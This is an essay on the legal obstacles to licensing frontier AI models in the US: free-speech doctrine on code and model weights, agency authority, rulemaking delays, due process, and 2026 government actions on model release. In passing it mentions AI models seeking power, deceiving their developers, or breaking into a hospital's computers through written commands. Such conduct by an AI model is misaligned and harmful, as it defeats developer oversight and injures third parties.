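If Congress let officials stop an AI company from publishing a training method, the company would probably challenge the law under the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. American courts are most suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a government ban or permission requirement that applies before speech is published. When the state punishes a speaker afterwards, the public has heard the speech and a jury can consider what harm it did, whereas a prior restraint relies on an official's prediction of that harm. Licensing and classification both apply before release, so they conflict with this doctrine whenever the thing released counts as speech.

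### From *Near* to the Pentagon Papers

In the 1920s a Minnesota law let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper. A judge used it against a Minneapolis paper that had accused local officials of protecting gangsters. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the publisher. It held that the main purpose of press freedom is to prevent such restraints on publication, but it allowed exceptions. In wartime, for example, the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships.

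In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher point out that classifying the documents had not itself restrained the press, so the government had to seek a court order. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. In an unsigned opinion, the Court held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of proof.

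Lawyers usually quote the test from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart. He would have allowed the order only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people." Mark and Scher attribute these words to the whole court, but only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion. White also stressed that Congress had not authorized such orders. A statute on AI research could remove that objection, but the government would still have to prove the harm.

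### When the state may license speech

Some licensing of speech is lawful if the procedure protects the applicant. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a theater owner had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court ruled for him and required three safeguards:

- The censor must decide within a short, fixed period.
- A court must be able to rule promptly.
- To stop the film, the censor must go to court and prove its case.

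Officials also need clear standards, so that they can't refuse people just because they dislike them. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the leading opinion relaxed the third safeguard for a city that licensed sexually oriented businesses, because the city was reviewing the businesses, not the content of each film. In 2002 the court held that permits for events in Chicago's parks did not need any of the *Freedman* procedures, because the rules did not depend on what people planned to say.

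Approval regulation fits badly with *Freedman*, which would require the agency to prove quickly that a product was dangerous. In a 1971 case on imported photographs, the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to go to court and allowed 60 days for the case to finish. Mark and Scher think an AI license could include all the safeguards, with the burden of proof on the government. That is possible, but such a license would be closer to the 1938 drug law, which gave the FDA a limited time to object, than to the modern drug law.

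Besides good procedures, a licensing agency would need a lawful reason to refuse a model. Maryland's censors, for example, could ban a film only if it was obscene, because obscenity has no First Amendment protection. How strong the agency's reason must be depends on what the rule targets.

| Kind of rule | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Order that stops a particular publication in advance | On Stewart's test, near-certain, direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
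| Rule based on the content of speech | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule (*strict scrutiny*) |
| Rule that burdens speech regardless of its content | An important interest and a rule that does not restrict much more speech than necessary (*intermediate scrutiny*) |
| Rule on conduct that is not speech | A rational reason |

Mark and Scher explain that a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements restricts speech based on its content, while a ban on all televised announcements after 10 p.m. does not.

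The Supreme Court has accepted national security as a reason to restrict speech under both kinds of scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it let the government forbid a group to train two designated terrorist organizations in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that either organization was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer from this that future harms from AI could also justify restrictions. But the law in *Holder* covered only people who worked with or for a terrorist group, and the court emphasized that independent advocacy remained legal. A developer who publishes model weights for everyone is more like an independent advocate than like someone working with a terrorist group.

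A more recent case may be more useful to regulators. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The court assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and largely accepted the government's prediction that China could exploit data on 170 million American users.

### What *Bernstein* decided, and what became of it

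The best-known case on computer code arose from the encryption controls of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and two programs, and the State Department told him he needed an export license for both the paper and the programs. The Commerce Department later took over the controls and exempted printed code, but still required a license to export the same code on a disk.

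In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein, who had challenged the export licensing rules for encryption software. The majority reasoned that programmers write *source code*, the readable form of a program, partly for other people, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. It found the rules unconstitutional because officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, the 90-day deadline for a decision no longer applied once officials referred an application to the president, and no court could review a refusal. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, since a few keystrokes turn it into a working program.

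In a footnote, the majority expressly left undecided whether *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, is speech, because Snuffle had not involved any. Mark and Scher report that the court refused to treat object code as speech, but the majority contrasted it with source code only to explain why source code is expressive. The majority also wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." The order it upheld did cover object code, but only because the judges couldn't separate the invalid parts of the regulations from the rest.

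The opinion also has no legal force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a history of the case, records that the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the 1999 opinion. The government then loosened the regulations, and the case went back to the trial court. Bernstein lost there in 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning the new rules had not harmed him enough to let him sue. In a brief from that stage, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, government lawyers complained that he was relying on an appellate decision that "no longer exists." Later courts can still find the withdrawn opinion's reasoning persuasive.

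### Later rulings on code

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a better authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They said courts should still consider a program's function when deciding whether the government may restrict it. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural." The judges sent the case back because the regulations had changed, but their ruling binds federal courts in four states.

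In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court, the Second Circuit, considered a hacker magazine's online posting of a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The judges accepted that even object code can be speech, since someone could write a novel in ones and zeros. But they upheld an order against posting the program because the copyright law behind the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. They applied intermediate scrutiny even though the order barred publication. In 2022 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., used similar reasoning to uphold the same law.

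Judges have treated files for printing guns similarly. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take its plans for a plastic pistol off the internet because posting them might be an unlicensed export. A federal judge refused to block the government in 2015. He treated the files as speech but found the export rule content-neutral and justified. An appeals court left his decision in place without settling the free speech question. In 2022 a Delaware judge also declined to block a state ban on distributing such files. Mark and Scher note that the judge did not need to decide whether the files were expressive.

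Since 2020 the Commerce Department has required a license to post files that are ready to 3D-print a gun, even though export controls exempt most other published information. Treating model weights the same way would close the gap in the 2025 rule that let developers avoid a license by publishing their weights.

### Are algorithms and weights speech?

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them in a readable language, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses. Mark and Scher think the protection might be weaker for a company's own software than for academic work, but they would not rely on that difference.

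Mark and Scher think free speech protections probably don't cover model weights. They compare weights to object code because the numbers instruct a machine and nobody discusses a model's trillions of parameters one at a time. They illustrate the distinction between expression and function with a skyscraper. Its design can be expressive, but the city may still regulate its fire exits.

That conclusion is not certain, because *Bernstein* did not decide whether object code is protected speech, and *Corley* was fairly favorable to protecting it. Few people read object code, and AI researchers may not read individual weights either, but they could testify that they share weights to reproduce each other's results and to study how models work. *Bernstein* relied on similar statements from cryptographers about how they used code.

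The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment limits its power to restrict open models. In another comment, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that courts might object on free speech grounds to export controls on published weights. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, replied that developers have no general right to distribute weights. Another Lawfare essay considered two objections to California's SB 1047, that weights resemble protected code and that model output is speech, and called the free speech case against the bill quite weak.

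Whether model weights count as speech may matter less than this dispute suggests. Courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions on code that they were willing to call speech, because the government was regulating what the code does. If a court treated weights the same way, a licensing agency would need better evidence to refuse a license, but it could still refuse one.

### Who is speaking when a model answers?

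Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model produces text. The model has no rights, and its developer usually doesn't know what text it will produce. Salib doesn't want output treated as protected speech because this protection would threaten the safety laws he considers necessary.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reached the opposite conclusion in a 2023 article, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. They agree that a model has no rights of its own, but argue that a developer may have a right to create it, and that users have a right to receive information and to use the model for their own speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda by mail, although its foreign authors may have had no First Amendment rights. Mark and Scher similarly expect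 courts to protect output as the amplified speech of a human user, but not as the speech of the model.

The users' argument seems stronger than the developers'. If a candidate asks a model to draft a speech and then delivers it, a ban on the speech would restrict the candidate. In 2024 a federal judge in California blocked a state law on deceptive election media after the maker of an AI-generated parody of Kamala Harris sued. The question is harder when a user asks for facts and nobody uses the answer to express anything.

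No court has settled whether the output of AI models is protected speech. In 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court treated some decisions by social media companies about what to show users as expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether this would hold if a company left the decisions to AI. A federal judge in Florida drew on Barrett's opinion in May 2025, when ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a mother whose son had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. The judge was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, notes that the case then settled without a definitive answer, and argues that many outputs qualify as speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls the judge's reasoning contrary to law and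 logic.

Lawsuits over harm are likely to produce more rulings on whether AI output is speech than disputes about licensing are. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. If judges in those cases decide that output is speech, developers will be able to use the rulings against a licensing agency.

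### How much authority does *The Progressive* have?

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint. They give only one example of a judge squarely upholding a rule that information is secret from the moment it is created, the 1979 order that blocked *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

That order is a very weak court precedent. Other judges can consider its reasoning, but a trial judge's decision does not bind them, even in the same district. Mark and Scher make the narrower claim that the order does not bind courts outside its own jurisdiction. It was also preliminary, so Judge Warren was predicting who would win after a full trial, and no appeals court reviewed it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government can make a private person's discovery secret.

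Some of that reasoning would help the government. A statute allowed the officials who sued the magazine to seek an order against publication, while the officials in the Pentagon Papers case had no such statute. Warren also distinguished technical details of a bomb from a history of government decisions, and a training method is closer to the technical details. But he thought that a wrong decision against the government could lead to nuclear war, and he had ample evidence of what hydrogen bombs do. He also accepted that the article would only help a country build one sooner. That is hard to reconcile with Stewart's requirement of immediate damage, and an appeals court might well have said so.

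A classification law could also rely on prosecution after publication. The Supreme Court usually defines a prior restraint as an order that forbids speech in advance, so a criminal penalty alone might not have to meet Stewart's test. White suggested in the Pentagon Papers case that the government might be able to prosecute newspapers even if it could not stop them from publishing. A court would still probably apply strict scrutiny, because the crime would depend on the content of the research. Prosecution would also come too late to keep a published method secret, though it could deter others from publishing.

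### A paper on cheaper training

Suppose a university researcher discovers how to train a frontier model at a tenth of the usual cost. She plans to post a paper on the method, and the government asks a judge to block publication under a new classification law.

The paper is scientific writing for other people, so it is clearly speech. The damage might well be irreparable, because nobody can withdraw the idea once others have read it. It is harder to show that the damage would be direct and immediate, because someone would first have to understand the paper, obtain enough chips, train a model for weeks or months, and then misuse it or lose control of it.

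Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet caused destruction that could serve as comparable evidence. Later incidents might strengthen the government's general case, but the government would still have to connect the expected damage to this paper, and it would probably lose. A rule requiring all AI researchers to submit papers for approval would be even harder to defend, because officials would be reviewing scientific ideas without a particular emergency.

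The government might have a stronger case for restricting a program that a researcher released with her paper. Under *Corley*, it could argue that it was restricting what the program does. But the restriction would achieve little if a competent engineer could recreate the program from her description.

If the researcher had agreed to submit her writing for review in return for access to secret government work, however, the government could probably enforce that agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a similar agreement signed by a former CIA officer.

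### Weights on the internet

Suppose a company wants to post a model's weights, and tests show that the model gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen. A licensing agency refuses permission.

If weights are not speech, the agency needs only a rational reason to refuse permission, which it has. If they are like the program in *Corley*, the refusal must pass intermediate scrutiny. Preventing an epidemic is clearly an important interest, and the test results are evidence that the danger is real. The company could still publish a paper about the model, sell access to it, or let approved researchers examine it. Since no condition could control the copies after release, refusing permission would not be excessive, and the agency would probably win.

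The company would reply that the rule regulates content, because the pathogen test looks at the text a model produces. Mark and Scher accept that a court might agree and apply strict scrutiny. They suggest that an agency could show narrow tailoring by defining dangerous capabilities precisely, using the companies' own safety policies as incomplete templates. The agency could also argue, as the government did about gun files, that it cares about what the files let people make.

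A refusal based only on computing power would be harder to defend. If the model had used more than 10^26 operations but passed every safety test, the agency would have to explain why publication was dangerous. It could more easily defend a rule that used the same number to decide which models need testing. An agency that refused a license because the model criticized the president would be discriminating by viewpoint and would almost certainly lose in court, however good its procedures were.

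### Paid access to a model

Suppose instead that the company keeps those weights on its own servers and sells access. This is less dangerous than publishing them, but refusing a license would prevent millions of people from receiving text, so it would interfere more directly with something courts may treat as speech.

Speech does not lose First Amendment protection because it is sold. In *303 Creative* (2023), a designer planned to sell wedding websites, and the Supreme Court called them "pure speech," although the state had called them a commercial product. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) compares the websites with Anthropic's models, which the company trains on written principles that its employees choose. The comparison is imperfect because the designer would have decided what each website said, while a developer sets general values and the model produces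 the words.

An essay in Lawfare argues that courts should apply strict scrutiny to rules aimed at language models, which developers train on speech rather than on, say, protein structures. A licensing rule that covered all models above a certain capability level, whatever their training data, would partly address that objection.

If a court did apply strict scrutiny, the agency would have trouble defending an outright refusal to license the model. A filter might block answers about pathogens but allow harmless ones, and the agency would have to show that the filter wasn't good enough. It could more easily defend requiring the company to use the filter, protect its servers and report serious incidents. The First Amendment could therefore make it harder to stop a company from selling access to a model than from publishing its weights, even though publication is more dangerous.

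The agency would have a stronger legal case if it were concerned with a model's actions rather than its answers. Mark and Scher say that safety tests mostly aim to prevent dangerous conduct, such as seeking power or deceiving developers, but they admit that the line is hard to draw because a language model also acts by producing text. Some cases are easier. The First Amendment does not protect breaking into a hospital's computers, even if a model with internet access does it by writing a command.

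## Legal authority and the speed of rulemaking

A licensing rule that satisfies the First Amendment could still fail if Congress never gave the agency the power to make it. Federal agencies have only the powers that statutes give them, and the Supreme Court has become less willing to find broad powers in old or vague statutes.

### Why an agency needs a clear statute

The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency set emission limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction." In 2015 the agency read that phrase as covering a shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) under the *major questions doctrine*, which requires an agency to point to clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of great economic and political significance. The court used similar reasoning to block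 a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers and the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans.

Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI models would raise a major question, partly because private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) took away another source of flexibility. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. If Congress required a license to "release" a frontier model, a court rather than the agency would decide whether a company releases a model when its own staff start using it.

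In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court applied this skepticism to emergency powers, ruling 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. The Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports, and President Trump had relied on it to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and they refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

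The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. That may be right, but a weaker doctrine would do little to help an agency without a clear statute, because all six justices in the majority looked for the tariff power in the statute's text and didn't find it.

Congress can be much vaguer about how an agency should use a power than about whether the agency has it. The Constitution requires only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls this requirement remarkably lax and notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for violating it only twice, both times in 1935. In that case, the Court rejected a similar challenge to how the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money for a communications subsidy. A statute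 that told an agency to refuse licenses to models that substantially increase the risk of a mass-casualty attack would probably meet the requirement, even if it let the agency choose the tests.

### Powers the government already has

LawAI's 2024 memorandum ranks existing powers by how useful they might be for overseeing frontier AI. The table follows that ranking but leaves out copyright and antitrust law.

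| Existing power | What it could require | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports on training runs and safety tests; priority for government orders | Gives no clear power to stop a company from releasing a model |
| Export controls | A license to send unpublished weights or methods abroad | Mostly exempts published information |
| IEEPA | Safety evaluations before a company sells access to a model across the border | Needs a foreign party and a foreign threat; exempts "informational materials" |
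| Conditions on federal money | Outside review before a contractor releases a model | Companies can turn down the money |
| Consumer protection law | Security practices, audits, even deletion of a model | Works one company at a time, mostly through settlements |
| Review of foreign investment | Approval before foreigners invest in an AI company | Does not cover companies without foreign investors |
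| Atomic Energy Act | A permit for models that could produce Restricted Data | Covers only nuclear information; invites free speech challenges |
| Laws against biological and chemical weapons | A court order against releasing a model that helps make them | The developer must "knowingly" assist; no such case exists |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Oversight of models that design biological agents | Courts would probably say that the statute does not reach so far |

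President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report their large training runs, security measures and safety test results. Congress passed the act during the Korean War and has to renew it periodically (the version LawAI described ran until September 2025). The order relied on a section that lets the government demand information from industry. Officials had mostly used that section for one-time surveys of defense industries, so a continuing duty to report was unusual.

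Critics of the order argued that the Act is about production, not restriction. LawAI calls this argument legally dubious, but Mark and Scher make much the same argument against using the Act for licensing. Both positions can be right, because asking a company about its training runs barely restricts it, unlike refusing to let it release a model.

LawAI describes a way to turn the Act into a partial licensing system. The president may "allocate" materials to promote national defense, so in theory the government could reserve scarce chips for companies that met its safety conditions. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the pandemic, officials used the related power to prioritize orders, but they did so to get more masks and ventilators made. This history would hurt the government in court. In the tariff case, the three justices who relied on the major questions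 doctrine thought it significant that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. Mark and Scher add that model weights can hardly be a scarce material, because anyone who has them can copy them.

Another section of the Act protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Developers could use such an agreement to set shared safety standards, or to pause together if one of them found a dangerous capability. LawAI thinks this could substitute for licensing, though a company could refuse to join.

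The tariff ruling weakened IEEPA less than the result suggests. The Act expressly lets the president use "licenses" and "prohibit" transactions, and the court gave blocking imports and banning transactions as examples of its normal use. Requiring a license to sell model access to foreign customers would therefore fit the text much better than a tariff did. But the Act covers only dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and it is unclear whether its exemption for informational materials includes model weights.

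Consumer protection law is the most flexible of these powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue over "unfair or deceptive" practices and has made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. It could argue that releasing a model without reasonable safety work is unfair to consumers. LawAI cites commentators who consider this an awkward tool for risks such as weapons development, which the agency has little experience with.

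Copyright is the oddest candidate. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company infringes, and authors accused OpenAI of training on more than 100,000 pirated books. The theoretical maximum is

100,000 × $150,000 = $15 billion

A ruling on that scale, with an order against using copyrighted text, could briefly halt large training runs. But the reasons would be unrelated to safety, and LawAI expects Congress to step in.

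Mark and Scher conclude that no existing power would let an agency restrict the publication of weights, restrict paid access or classify AI research. LawAI broadly agrees. Together, the existing powers could give the government a good deal of information, some control over foreign dealings and influence over its own suppliers. But none gives an agency a general power to stop an American company from releasing a model to Americans. The government has even less authority to classify AI research, because the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear secrets.

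### An agency the president controls

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from political pressure by putting them under a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection is unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding regulations, decides cases itself or sues in the government's name. An AI licensing agency would probably do all three. The reasoning probably also covers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where Trump had dismissed a commissioner a year earlier.

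The same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI agency could not claim.

Congress can still require the Senate to confirm the agency's leaders, set a quorum, or require more than a bare majority for a decision. Suppose an AI commission had five members, three of them from the president's party, and needed four votes to grant a license. At least one member of the other party would have to agree, so the president's party could not approve a favored company's model alone. If the commission instead needed four votes to refuse a license, the other party's members could protect a company that the president disliked, but they could also block the refusal of a dangerous model. Congress would have to decide whether wrongly granting a license is worse than wrongly refusing one.

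### How long a rule takes

Once an agency has the authority, it normally has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act and a 1993 executive order on White House review. For a significant rule, Mark and Scher set out these steps:

1. The agency drafts the rule and sends it to the White House budget office, which has up to 90 days to review it.
2. It publishes the draft and takes public comments for 30 to 60 days, or up to 180 for a complex rule.
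3. It responds to the comments and writes the final rule, with no fixed time limit.
4. The budget office reviews the final version for up to 90 more days.

With a 60-day comment period, the steps that have limits take up to

90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days

Rulemakings with a 180-day comment period take 360 days. Independent commissions were exempt from White House review of their rules until President Trump extended the review to them in February 2025.

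The Paperwork Reduction Act adds another procedure. An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people needs the budget office's approval, and a licensing agency would have to ask developers many questions. A rule for only a handful of developers would not escape, because the government treats any reporting duty in a general rule as covering at least ten people. Mark and Scher list these steps:

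| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Internal approval of the first notice | 60 |
| Publication | 4 |
| Public comment | 60 |
| Internal approval of the second notice | 60 |
| Publication | 4 |
| Preparing the request | 10 |
| Reviewing and submitting it | 10 |
| Budget office review | 60 |
| Total | 268 |

They give the total as 208 days, which leaves out the budget office's review at the end.

If the agency finished the rule before seeking approval for its forms, the two procedures would take 508 days, or almost 17 months. It could save much of that time by seeking the approval while it took comments on the rule. But it might need a new approval whenever it changed its questions, which could happen often as safety tests improved.

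Suppose an agency had sent a draft rule to the White House on September 12, 2024, the day OpenAI released its preview of o1. By May 2025, 240 days later, OpenAI had already released o3, a stronger model. By February 2026, 508 days after the agency sent the draft, GPT-5 had been out for six months.

If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a technical threshold in the rule would also be out of date by the time the rule took effect. A capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 4.9 × 10^25 after 240 days and 2.2 × 10^25 after 508.

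An agency would not need a new rule for every AI model. Mark and Scher warn that White House review alone would take too long for an agency to regulate the newest model, but an agency can decide on a new product under existing rules. The FDA does this when it approves a drug, and the steps above do not apply to that decision. An AI agency could likewise refuse a model on the day its tests came back, under a rule it had made years earlier. The slow timetable is a problem mainly for the parts of a rule that go out of date, such as thresholds and lists of required tests.

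### Faster procedures and what they cost

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt both licensing and research classification from public comment, White House review and the paperwork rules. Congress can do so expressly, or it can set a deadline too short for the usual steps. Exemption by Congress is the safest route legally, but it requires legislation, and Congress has yet to pass a licensing law.

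Without such an exemption, an agency can skip public comment if it has "good cause," for example in an emergency. In 2003, more than a year after the September 11 attacks, the government issued a rule without prior comment for revoking the certificates of pilots it considered security risks. A federal appeals court still accepted that waiting for comments would have been dangerous. But a district court blocked the government's mask mandate for travelers during the pandemic, partly because officials had not justified skipping comment. Courts say they read the exception narrowly. An AI agency could use it after discovering a specific danger, but if the agency cited only the speed of AI development, which is a permanent condition, a judge might ask why it had not started earlier.

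Rules that involve military or foreign affairs functions are also exempt from public comment. This exemption fits a rule on sending model weights to China better than a rule on releasing a chatbot in Ohio. Foreigners might misuse the chatbot, but if that were enough to qualify, almost any rule on technology would be exempt.

The agency could also put the technical details in guidance, which it can usually change without taking public comments. The rule would state the goal, such as preventing substantial help with biological weapons, and the guidance would describe tests the agency would accept as evidence. The FAA's figures for acceptable failure rates work in much this way. But guidance does not bind anyone, so a developer could propose other tests. If the agency rejected all tests except its own, a court might treat the guidance as a rule that the agency had made illegally.

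An agency that used these shortcuts would still have to explain its rule. Courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict the evidence. But without public comment, the agency would hear mainly from the people it chose to call, probably the largest developers. Academics and small companies might learn of a mistake in a required test only after the rule was in force.

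The *Slaughter* decision makes it riskier to drop procedural requirements for rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use such requirements to limit a president's influence over agencies, now that it can no longer protect most commissioners from dismissal. Mark and Scher, writing before the decision, proposed removing several of them. An agency that could change its standards overnight, with leaders the president could dismiss at any time, would be fast, but developers would have little protection from a president who wanted to punish one of them or favor another.

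A narrower exemption would avoid much of this. Congress could require full rulemaking procedure for the basic rule but let the agency change thresholds and tests immediately. The agency would have to take comments afterwards, and each change would expire after a year unless the agency justified keeping it. NOAA's special conditions on the most advanced imaging satellites already expire this way.

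### Refusing or withdrawing a license

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Mark and Scher discuss the Fourteenth Amendment, which applies to the states, but courts use largely the same tests for both. Due process generally requires the government to tell people what it plans to do, give them a chance to respond and have someone impartial decide.

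These protections apply only if the person has a legitimate claim to the thing at stake. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin university chose not to rehire a professor after his one-year contract ended and gave no reasons. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because his contract promised him nothing beyond that year. A developer applying for its first license may be in a similar position, since it is seeking permission it does not yet have.

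An applicant has a stronger claim to due process if the law obliges the agency to license everyone who meets set criteria. Free speech law pushes Congress toward such criteria, so a well-drafted AI statute might also give applicants due process rights. Even without those rights, the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to notify an applicant promptly of a refusal and briefly state the grounds, and a company can usually challenge a final refusal in court.

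Withdrawing a license requires more care. Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they posted security for the damages, without first considering whether they were likely to be at fault. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court required a hearing on that question before the suspension. Courts decide how much procedure is required by weighing the importance of what the person would lose, the risk of a mistake, the extent to which better procedures would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government.

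The developer of a frontier model could lose billions of dollars in sales, and the risk of a mistake is considerable because safety tests are unreliable. Both points favor a hearing where the company's engineers can see and dispute the test results. The government's interest could still outweigh them in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize spoiled food before its owner had a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. An agency that found a model helping users make a pathogen could probably suspend paid access at once and hold the hearing within days.

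Mark and Scher favor licenses that lapse without renewal, so that nobody acquires a permanent claim. Under current law this would help less than they expect, because a license for a continuing activity stays in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. If Congress wanted AI licenses to end on schedule, it would have to exempt them from that rule. Mark and Scher also favor approval at the planning stage, before the developer has spent large sums. They leave open whether a company refused approval after training could demand compensation for its investment.

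In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud in its own hearings, because defendants had a right to a jury. In June 2026 it allowed the Federal Communications Commission to issue fines without a jury trial. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that the justices reasoned that such an order only states the agency's view and the company does not have to pay right away. An AI agency could probably issue fines on the same terms, but a developer that refused to pay could keep selling its model while the case went to court. To stop the sales sooner, the agency would have to suspend the developer's license.

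## How governments control the release of frontier models

In June 2026 the US government cut off all customers' access to two of Anthropic's models, although it had no licensing statute. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing system. Later in June, OpenAI held back a new model at the government's request. Members of Congress have since proposed several ways to give such decisions a legal basis.

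### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model more skilled at cybersecurity than earlier models, including the skills attackers need. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the FDA's. The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

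Trump signed a much milder order on June 2. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, sets up this process:

1. Federal agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models score highly enough to count as a "covered frontier model."
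2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure, for example, strengthen their defenses early.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered. Because the benchmarks are classified, a developer can't work out whether its model is covered. Just Security, a law and policy publication, notes that the order doesn't expressly say what the 30 days of access are for.

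An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days. An essay in Lawfare describes a narrower worry behind the public arguments about China, which was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. The final order therefore kept a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model.

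That disclaimer is weaker than it sounds because it limits only what officials may do under that section. Another section preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws, including export control law.

Within days OpenAI agreed to take part, and Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right." Anthropic called it an important step. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to join, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

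### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 was the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic sold to the public, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the US government on June 12 ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

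The government called this an export control directive and cited national security authorities. It was issued by the Commerce Department, which can impose a license requirement on a single exporter by letter. The order didn't mention American customers, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because that was the only way to be sure of complying. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people online doesn't normally know their nationalities.

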